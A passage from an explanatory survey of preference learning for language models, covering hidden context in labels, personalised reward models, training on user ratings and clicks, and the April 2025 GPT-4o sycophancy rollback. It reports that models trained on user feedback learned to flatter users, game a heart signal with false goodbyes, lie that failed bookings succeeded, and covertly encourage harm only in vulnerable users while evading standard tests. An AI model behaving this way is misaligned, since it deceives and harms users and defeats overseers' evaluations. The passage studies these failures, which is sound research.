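where Φ turns any number into a probability, much as the logistic function does, but follows the bell curve. A larger spread brings the prediction closer to 50%. In the other version, the network assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The range represents how much a response's value varies with the hidden context, so it doesn't shrink to a single point as the developer collects more labels.

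The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without giving the reward model the standard behind each label. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard so that the reward model could not infer the standard from the prompt.

One measure of hidden context is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses, where a lower share indicates more hidden context. For the version of the method with an average and a spread, this share was 89% for helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for the mixture. The method therefore detected the conflict without being given the information that the labels followed two standards.

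The team then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to answer something it should refuse. One asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. For each of 187 prompts, the researchers had one safe response and one that answered the request. They counted how often a reward model scored the unsafe response higher, and measured how accurately the model predicted which responses to ordinary prompts people found more helpful.

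| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

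The cautious versions judge a response by the 1st percentile of its scores instead of the average. An article on cutting down stop signs is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other, so its scores vary widely. Its average is high, but its 1st percentile is lower than a refusal's.

The improvement came from the cautious scoring, which at best reduced the number of jailbroken responses preferred from 47 to 25 out of 187. Predicting a range didn't help by itself, since both versions, when judged on their averages, preferred more jailbroken responses than the ordinary reward model did. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a policy on them. GPT-3.5's relabelling had also made the conflict between the standards sharper than in the original data.

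Caution suits this case because a response that is unacceptable by either standard should usually be avoided. It might not suit the college chatbot, because students disagree about information on the grant, and penalizing divisive responses could make the chatbot even less likely to mention it.

A separate range for each response also doesn't record who holds which view. Suppose a tutoring program chooses two lessons, each suiting half of the students. The predicted ranges are the same whether both lessons suit the same half or each half gets one that suits it. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue that this missing information matters little when a model is judged on single responses, but can make a sequence of decisions unfair.

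Their alternative is to learn a set of reward functions, ideally including one for each group, without knowing who belongs to which group. They start with many random candidates and put the labels in random order. They remove candidates that contradict the first label, then those that contradict the second, and so on, but skip any label that would eliminate all remaining candidates. Different groups' labels may contradict each other, so the order of the labels influences which candidates remain. Repeating this with new orderings and slightly altered candidates produces reward functions that fit different groups.

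### Finding out which types of labeller exist

To serve different groups, a developer needs data that can distinguish them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that one comparison from each person may not be enough, even with infinitely many people. In their proof, half of the population has some set of tastes and the other half has exactly the opposite. The labels for every pair then split 50–50, whatever those tastes are and however strong they are.

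Asking people to pick the best of three responses can distinguish labellers who disagree from labellers who don't care. Suppose a grieving user could receive a very religious reply, a mildly religious one or a secular one. Half of the labellers score these 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, extended to three options, every comparison between two of the replies splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about religion. When labellers choose among all three, the very religious and secular replies each get about 44% of the choices and the mildly religious one gets 12%. If nobody cared about religion, each would get a third.

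Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that choices among three or more responses can determine the full distribution of people's tastes, even if each person makes only one choice. The theorem assumes that the responses vary enough and that the score a person gives a response is a weighted sum of the response's known traits. The rankings OpenAI collected for InstructGPT contain this kind of information, but the usual loss discards it by splitting each ranking into pairs.

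If each labeller has provided several labels, a developer can also sort labellers into types. Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm starts with several copies of a language model, one for each type. It estimates the probability that a labeller belongs to each type, based on how well that type's model predicts their choices. It then trains each model on everyone's labels, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps.

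A developer who can deploy only one model still has to combine the types' interests. The zero point of each type's scores is arbitrary, so comparing the scores can't show which type is worst off. Chidambaram and colleagues instead measure how much reward each type loses compared with having its own model, a difference that doesn't depend on the zero point. Their method then minimizes the largest loss.

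### What repeated labels add

A 50–50 split can also arise without any lasting difference between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that would produce it:

- Every labeller is equally likely to choose either response each time.
- Half of the labellers always choose A, and the other half always choose B.
- Nobody has a preference, but the form requires everyone to pick one.

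It makes sense for a developer to average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second, and ask a better question in the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer can't use anonymous labels on a pair to distinguish the three cases, no matter how many labels there are.

Showing the same pair to the same person twice reveals whether disagreement is lasting. If τ is the amount of lasting disagreement, from 0 to 1, then

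disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = τ / 2

For example, if two labellers disagree 50% of the time but each contradicts their own earlier choice only 10% of the time, τ is 0.8. This assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement, which it won't be if people remember the first. Repeating a comparison can't distinguish a random choice from a forced one, so developers also need to let some labellers say they have no preference.

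In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably choose the right action only when they had both repeated labels and labels given with an option to abstain. They used 512 ordinary labels for each pair, plus up to 64 repeated ones and 64 with the option to abstain. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so developers would have to pool similar pairs or check a small sample thoroughly.

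Knowing which labels came from the same person also helps. Shirali and colleagues show that having each person label two pairs is enough to estimate how much tastes vary, and they use that estimate to correct DPO. The corrected version gets closer to the policy with the highest average reward but doesn't reach it exactly.

With a label from every type on every pair, the average can be recovered exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one type chooses y₁ over y₂ are e raised to that type's gap in scores. The odds of everyone choosing y₁, as opposed to everyone choosing y₂, are the product of these, so

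log-odds of a unanimous choice = sum of the types' gaps

Dividing by the number of types gives the average gap. Shirali and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF pairs relabelled by three artificial types, who preferred long, short and medium text. Training on unanimous labels instead of anonymous ones raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and raised DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%.

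However, this method discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that finds the right answer by training the policy directly on such labels must also discard these pairs. They suggest learning a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the labels but requires knowing each labeler's type.

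### Reward models for one person

A developer who can recognise returning users doesn't have to average labels across them, but few users would label the thousands of pairs needed to train a model of their own.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a reward model that shares most of what it learns across users. An encoder network summarises a few of a user's labelled pairs as a list of numbers, z, and the reward model then scores responses as r(x, y, z). Training adjusts both networks so that z, computed from some of a user's labels, helps predict that user's other labels. It also penalises values of z that are far from a standard distribution, which helps the model handle new users. For a new user, the encoder computes z from the answers to two to eight questions, without further training.

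The team tested this with simulated users. In one dataset, users disagreed about how to rank pets. In the others, each user judged UltraFeedback responses by one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows how accurately each method predicted the users' choices.

| Dataset and language model | One pooled score | Range of scores | Personal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, pairs that divide users (GPT-2) | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
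| Two types of user (GPT-2) | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four types of user (GPT-2) | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |
| Two types of user (Llama 2 7B) | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |

The researchers removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all users agreed, so a single score could hardly do better than guessing. Real people agree on many pairs, which leaves less room to improve on a single score. The improvement also shrank from 25 points to 8 when there were four types of user instead of two.

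Choosing questions carefully means the user has to answer fewer of them. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues selected the questions whose answers would reveal the most about z, and got the same performance with half as many questions.

The method can fail when each user provides few labels. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model may then learn to ignore z, the encoder's summary of the user, and score responses the same way for everyone. To prevent this, they create an imaginary opposite of each user by reversing all of that user's labels. The opposite's z should mirror the real user's, and training the encoder towards this makes z harder to ignore. They report that this reduces the failure and improves predictions.

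Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a simpler structure borrowed from recommendation systems. The reward model gives each response several scores instead of one, and user i's personal score is a weighted sum of them:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · R(x, y)

Here R(x, y) is the list of shared scores and wᵢ is the user's list of weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. Training on many users' labels determines both. For a new user, the developer keeps R fixed and fits only the weights. With eight shared scores, that means fitting seven free numbers instead of billions of parameters. Bose and colleagues report that this predicts new users' choices better than earlier methods.

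Several other methods use the same idea. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) needs only a few dozen labelled pairs to fit a new user's weights by logistic regression. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) asks fewer questions by choosing the pairs for which the user's answer is most uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a network to estimate the weights from a few examples in one pass, instead of fitting them.

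Eight labels from a new user carry at most eight bits of information about their preferences. If the labels match the user's actual preference 84% of the time, they carry about three bits, enough to distinguish roughly eight types of user at best. These methods work because they have already learned the main ways in which tastes differ from other people's labels, and need the new user's labels only to determine where that user fits in. Someone whose tastes don't resemble any combination of those in the training data will get a poor model.

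Labels may not be the best source of this information. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared several personal reward models with a small ranking network that needs no labelled pairs from the user. The language model was given the user's profile before writing the candidates, and the network chose the candidate closest to what the user would have written. The network did about as well as Poddar and colleagues' method on all three datasets. A profile may make the questionnaire unnecessary when enough of a user's writing, or other information about them, is available.

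### Whether to personalise

A shared reward model can fail many people even when it's accurate on average, which is the argument for personal reward models. Under strong optimisation, for example, the 27% of labellers who would choose the blunt reply to the panicking presenter almost never get it. Poddar and colleagues argue that people from under-represented groups lose most from this. The compromise in a shared model also depends on who labelled the data and which responses they compared, so it isn't neutral.

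The argument against personal reward models is that they learn whatever the user rewards, including agreement with false beliefs. In a pooled dataset, labels from people who don't share a belief can counteract labels from those who do. A personal model removes much of that protection. Over time, users could end up in echo chambers, each reading a different account of the same events. Accuracy at predicting a user's choices doesn't measure this harm, because a model that scores flattery highly accurately predicts the choices of someone who likes flattery.

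Once the policy has learned to write only what a user agrees with, new labels may not correct this. The pairs it generates for comparison no longer include a good opposing argument, so the user's labels can't show that the user would have found one convincing.

Shirali and colleagues think a single policy may be preferable where a widely accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, someone who wants instructions for cutting down a stop sign would label them as the better response, and a reward model fitted accurately to that person's labels would also score them higher.

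Some disagreements don't require a choice between the two. Students disagree about the Pell Grant mainly because their circumstances differ, so the college chatbot could ask whether a student needs financial help and apply the same standard of helpfulness to everyone. Developers could also combine a shared score for accuracy and safety with a personal one for tone and length. This is difficult with methods such as LoRe, which learn the shared scores from labels without specifying what each one measures. If people who like a warm tone also tend to like agreement, one score may reward both traits, and a user who asks for warmth will get agreement as well.

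## Learning from ratings and clicks by users

A company with a popular chatbot can collect feedback without hiring anyone. Its users rate responses, copy them, complain about them or leave. Unlike hired labellers, they judge answers to questions they actually had. They also follow no labelling instructions and give feedback only when they feel like it.

Most ratings and clicks are not comparison labels. A thumbs-up applies to only one response, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss requires a pair. Developers can instead train a network to predict whether a response will get a thumbs-up, or use Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains the policy on single responses marked good or bad. A product produces ordinary comparison labels only when it shows users two responses and asks them to choose.

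### What an action may mean

Each kind of feedback has an obvious interpretation and at least one other.

| Action | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up, or a heart | The response was good | The user was being polite, or enjoyed the flattery |
| Thumbs down | The response was wrong or unhelpful | The user disliked a correct answer or a justified refusal |
| Choosing one of two displayed responses | That response was better | The user clicked on either one to get on with the task |
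| Copying | The response was worth keeping | The user wants to show a friend a silly mistake |
| Regenerating | The first response was poor | The user wants several ideas to choose from |
| Follow-up message | Something was missing or wrong | The user has thought of something new |

Users rarely rate a chatbot's messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often give one as they say goodbye. Hearts have some connection with lasting satisfaction. When the share of messages with a heart on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and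 in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who were going to return anyway may also give more hearts.

Follow-up messages are more common than ratings and clicks, and contain more information. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again with a correction, a clarification or other feedback. Another 4.8% repeated a request without adding anything, which is like pressing the regenerate button. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

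A correction can reveal a preference the user hadn't stated. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, give the example "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The user wanted a label all along but mentioned it only after seeing a plot without one. Praise is less trustworthy. In conversations from the website behind Chatbot Arena, Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for going along with a jailbreak, to encourage it to continue. Software also has trouble recognising feedback. GPT-4o-mini was right only 55% of the time when it sorted every follow-up message in a set of conversations into praise, complaint or neither.

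Users usually give no explicit feedback, and researchers have interpreted this in opposite ways. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) treats a user's departure as a sign that the last response was poor, though it describes such signals as crude. A user who leaves may instead have got what they came for. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) counts moving on to the next stage as approval.

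Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 responses please the user and one of those 600 gets a heart. A developer who counts a missing heart as disapproval mislabels 599 of the 999 responses without one.

### Correcting for silence

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, designed a method called ImplicitRM to deal with this. They use copying as their example and assume that a user copies a response only if the user is both satisfied with it and "active", meaning inclined to copy satisfactory responses of this kind.

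Assuming that a copied response is a good one creates two problems. The data contain no definite negatives, because an uncopied response may be good or bad. People also copy some kinds of response more than others. They often copy a useful factual answer into a document but seldom copy a friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it.

If users copy some kinds of satisfying replies more often than others, a reward model that predicts copying can rank a less satisfying reply higher. Suppose a chatbot could answer a user who is panicking about a presentation with either a list of opening lines or a warm reply, and that only satisfied users copy replies. The list would satisfy 50% of users, and 40% of those would copy it, for a copying rate of 20%. The warm reply would satisfy 80%, but only 5% of those would copy it, for a rate of 4%. The reward model would therefore score the list five times as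 high. If satisfied users were equally likely to copy either reply, the model would correctly score the warm one higher.

ImplicitRM sorts responses into four groups, according to whether the user was satisfied and whether the user was active. Only the satisfied, active group produces copies. The method trains one network to estimate p, the probability that a response satisfies the user, and another to estimate t, the probability that the user is active. For an uncopied response, the probabilities of the other three groups are

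- satisfied but passive: p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)
- dissatisfied but active: (1 − p)t / (1 − pt)
- dissatisfied and passive: (1 − p)(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The denominator is the probability that the user doesn't copy the response. With p at 0.8 and t at 0.05, an uncopied warm reply has a 79% chance of belonging to the satisfied but passive group.

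The network that estimates satisfaction then minimises

−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

where w is the probability that the user was satisfied. It is 1 for a copied response and p(1 − t) / (1 − pt) for an uncopied one. The uncopied warm reply therefore counts as 79% of a good example and 21% of a bad one, whereas a method that treats silence as disapproval would set w to 0. A similar loss trains the other network, using the probability that the user was active. Training alternates between computing these weights from the current estimates and adjusting the networks with the weights held fixed.

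Wang and colleagues prove that if the group probabilities are correct, this loss equals, on average, the loss a developer would compute from every user's true satisfaction. These probabilities are hard to get right because the copying rate gives only the product p × t. A rate of 4% fits p = 0.8 and t = 0.05 as well as p = 0.05 and t = 0.8. Separating p from t requires an assumption about how satisfaction and activity vary.

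Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on three datasets with explicit ratings rather than real clicks. They split the ratings into good and bad and hid some of the good ones to imitate users giving no feedback. They then measured how much of the variation in the true labels each method's predictions explained, where 1 would be perfect.

| Dataset | Silence counted as disapproval | Best of 14 other methods | ImplicitRM |
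|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Existing techniques therefore achieved most of the improvement over the naive method, and on two of the datasets some of them had a smaller average error than ImplicitRM. Both of ImplicitRM's corrections still improved its results. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure fell from 0.79 to 0.68 without the satisfied but passive group, and to 0.65 when the researchers stopped the second network from learning. They also used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With ImplicitRM, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 92.6% of the Qwen model's responses to HarmBench's harmful requests safe, compared with 83.8% with the naive reward model and 90.6% with the best alternative.

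The simulation made the problem easier than it is in a real product. The chance that a simulated user acted depended on whether the response was good, and the researchers then hid positive feedback at random. They didn't make users more likely to copy factual answers than friendly ones, which is the case that motivates the method. The networks also took as input the hidden states of an existing reward model already trained on ordinary preference data. ImplicitRM treats every copy as approval, so it would count a response as good even if the user copied it to show a friend a silly mistake.

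### Training on what real users like

Han and colleagues trained models on feedback from real users and tested the resulting models on other users. They fitted a reward model to a million messages from the Meta chatbot, counting the tenth that had received a heart as positive and the rest as negative. This labelling is reasonable for predicting hearts, though poor for estimating satisfaction. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave hearts.

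They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score well on three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They made three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
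| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the middle version runs from about 1% to 19%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The responses became more cheerful but not longer, and safety scores fell.

Feedback from real conversations can mislead. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because contented users tend to give one when they leave. The version trained most heavily on hearts learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving, sometimes on every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

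*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeated training of a social chatbot on feedback from its users, reports a similar failure. Engagement rose over many versions but fell at version 12, even though the reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's responses higher more than 70% of the time. A second reward model, trained on internal traffic, had diverged sharply from the first, which the researchers took as a warning of overfitting.

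Training on users' written complaints can improve more than a chatbot's tone. Jin and colleagues turn a complaint into a comparison label by having a model rewrite the response that drew it, with the rewrite as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. They discard rewrites that a reward model scores lower than the originals, then train on the remaining pairs with DPO. For requests that drew no complaint, they summarise the user's past conversations and have an existing reward model use the summary to rank 64 new responses.

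When applied to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both methods outperformed strong alternatives at following instructions and suiting individual users. The first method raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users were simulated and pointed out which step of a solution was wrong. The second won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, after correction for length. That result came partly from the existing reward model and partly from the users.

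*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a method without the rewrite. It compares the probabilities the model gives to each token of its response with and without the user's reply in its context, and trains the model towards the probabilities it gives with the reply. Training this way on WildChat improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without harming other abilities.

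Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used complaints to train a model. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 WildChat requests, with and without seeing the complaints that the original answers had drawn, then trained Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate each set of new answers. On MT-Bench, a set of short questions, Vicuna scored 6.9 out of 10 when GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaints and 6.4 when it hadn't. On WildBench, whose requests are longer and more detailed, Vicuna scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them. It had scored 26.0 before this training, so learning from the complaints made it worse there. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows detailed instructions less closely.

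### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI gave two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, gave more detail on 2 May 2025. GPT-4o's training combined several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the responses. The update added another signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

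Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' response, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

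OpenAI knew these facts from its own records, but its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is an inference, which it called an early assessment. OpenAI believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable responses. But it reported no experiment that removed the new ratings signal and kept the rest of the update, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

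The explanation is plausible because a new signal can outweigh an old one even if the old one stays the same. Suppose flattery lowers a response's score by 0.2 points under the primary signal and raises it by 0.3 under the ratings. Adding the ratings changes the total effect from −0.2 to +0.1. If the reference model flatters 30% of the time and β is 0.1, the ideal policy flatters about 5% of the time before the ratings are added and 54% afterward.

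OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Later that year, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) tested several models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Giving a model a stored profile of the user tended to make it more agreeable, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The size of the effect varied by model and type of context.

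After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when user trials look good, and to giving more weight to testers' impressions. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, it had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

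### What people reward in advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) measured how people respond to a chatbot that takes their side. The researchers first gave 11 leading models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable conduct. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

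Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. Afterwards, the people whose behaviour the chatbot had endorsed rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those whose behaviour it had criticised. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

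People nevertheless preferred the endorsing replies. They rated these replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and in the live conversations were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. Each person saw only one kind of reply, so these ratings are more like a thumbs-up than a choice between two responses. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't make it less persuasive.

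The experiments compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral reply, and all the participants were in the United States. Cheng and colleagues also did not track what happened to the relationships. In the live conversations, some participants may have been in the right, and encouraging them to apologize could have been the worse advice. The imagined disputes partly avoid this problem because Reddit users had already judged who was at fault.

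If users reward such replies, training on their ratings could produce worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with users simulated by language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with KTO on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. In another, a booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure.

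Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful. The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2% of the users who talked to the model as a therapist rewarded harmful support. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful support, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

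A policy can't easily do this to hired labellers, because it usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its response. But a user's own messages and history may reveal what that user will reward. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change in the trained models, and the scores didn't change at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

Adding ordinary safety data did little to help, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

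The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that a model can find and exploit a small group of users if that group's ratings reward it for doing so. They don't estimate how often this would happen in a product, because the researchers tested only simulated users and wrote the instructions that made those users reward harm. The researchers also call one of the four settings unrealistic.

### Approval now and benefit later

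The best argument for using this feedback is that it comes from the people the chatbot serves. Hired labellers judge by a developer's guidelines, which Han and colleagues argue may not match what ordinary users care about. Users also bring a wider range of requests. On Jin and colleagues' measure of variety, WildChat's conversations scored 0.87 and HH-RLHF's scored 0.75. Users can also learn facts that a labeller can't. Someone who runs a program the chatbot wrote finds out whether it works and may come back with the error message.

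Developers can trust users' approval more when users can tell, before rating a response, whether it helped them. A user can see immediately that a plot is missing a label, but the effect of advice about a quarrel may take months to appear, and by then users will not go back to change their ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users who judge answers to their own prompts may also reward agreement more than a stranger would.

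Measuring satisfaction over a longer period, as OpenAI promised, only partly solves this problem. Han and colleagues suggest training on whether people keep using the chatbot, but Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour. Asking users a month later whether the advice was good would at least give them time to see its results. But someone who never apologised because the chatbot said they were right might still remember the advice as excellent.

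## Finding out what a preference dataset rewards

A developer wants to know what preference labels reward before training a model on them, whether the labels come from hired labellers or from users. Nobody can read 200,000 pairs closely, and hardly any come with a reason for the choice. A developer can guess a trait, such as politeness, and count how often the more polite response wins, but this finds only traits someone has thought of. Movva and colleagues designed a method that also finds traits nobody has guessed, and applied it to seven public datasets.

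### From pairs of responses to named traits

The method starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues computed an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each response in a pair and subtracted one from the other. The subtraction largely cancels out whatever the two responses share, such as their subject, so the resulting list, d, represents how they differ.

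The individual numbers in d have no clear meaning. To split d into recognisable parts, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild its input from a very short summary. Its first layer turns d into 32 numbers, called features. The software then sets all but the largest to zero, leaving about four per pair on average. From these, a second layer reconstructs the original list:

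d ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

Each z is a feature's value for this pair, and each v is a list of 1,536 numbers that stays the same for all pairs. Training adjusts both layers to make the reconstruction as close as possible. Because each pair can use only a few features, the network reconstructs best when each v represents a difference that recurs across many pairs.

A feature's sign shows which response has more of the trait. For the panicking presenter, one feature might be positive because the first response is more sympathetic, and another might be negative because the second is more direct. Most of the others might be zero. This step doesn't use the labels, so it finds the dataset's measurable preferences.

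Next, to name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is very strong and describes what sets the responses apart, for example "uses emojis". It does this five times with different pairs. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits each description better. The researchers keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if even that correlation could be due to chance.

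On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed this test. Only about five passed when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising lists of numbers. The autoencoder's descriptions matched its features only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.33, so Movva and colleagues advise reading some of the pairs before relying on a description.

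The last step brings in the labels. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

log-odds of choosing y₁ = α + βz + γℓ

where ℓ is the number of words in y₁ minus the number in y₂. The weight β shows how well the trait predicts the choice when the difference in length stays the same. Without the length term, a trait such as "gives a detailed explanation" would get credit for length. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is how much more often a response should win if it has more of the trait than its rival instead of less. Because each regression includes only one trait besides length, a trait can still get credit for another that usually accompanies it.

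### How much of the choice the features capture

Movva and colleagues used AUC to compare how well all the features together predict labels with how well a reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model predicts them. AUC is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a model gives a higher chance of a "first response" label to a randomly chosen pair in which the labeller chose the first response than to one in which the labeller chose the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

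Averaged over five datasets, AUC was 0.672 for the features and 0.766 for the reward model.

| Dataset | Reward model | Features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

On Chatbot Arena, a short list of traits predicts votes almost as well as a reward model does, but on HH-RLHF it misses most of what the reward model learns. One reason may be that the embeddings cover only the responses, while in HH-RLHF the quality of a response depends heavily on whether the prompt is an ordinary request or a provocation. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because an embedding is unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The results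 therefore apply to matters of taste and judgement.

Some of Community Alignment's labellers had written down why they chose a response, and the method never used these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four strongest features, compared with 33.3% for four random features that were inactive in the pair. But a match only required the same subject, so praise for discussing AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The test supports the claim that the features identify what labellers were thinking about, but it doesn't show whether they liked it.

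### What the labels turned out to reward

In Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), refusing the user's request had the strongest effect, lowering a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values for this feature and found that one response had usually declined a toxic request while the other had fulfilled it. Avoiding sexual content lowered the win rate by 14 points, and voters still disliked it after the researchers removed all pairs containing an explicit refusal. Headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 points.

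HH-RLHF's labellers had the opposite preference about dangerous requests. Responses lost 14 points when they engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it. Developers often combine preference datasets, and combining these two would train a reward model on contradictory labels. The datasets also conflict over tone, since jokes helped responses on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt them in HH-RLHF.

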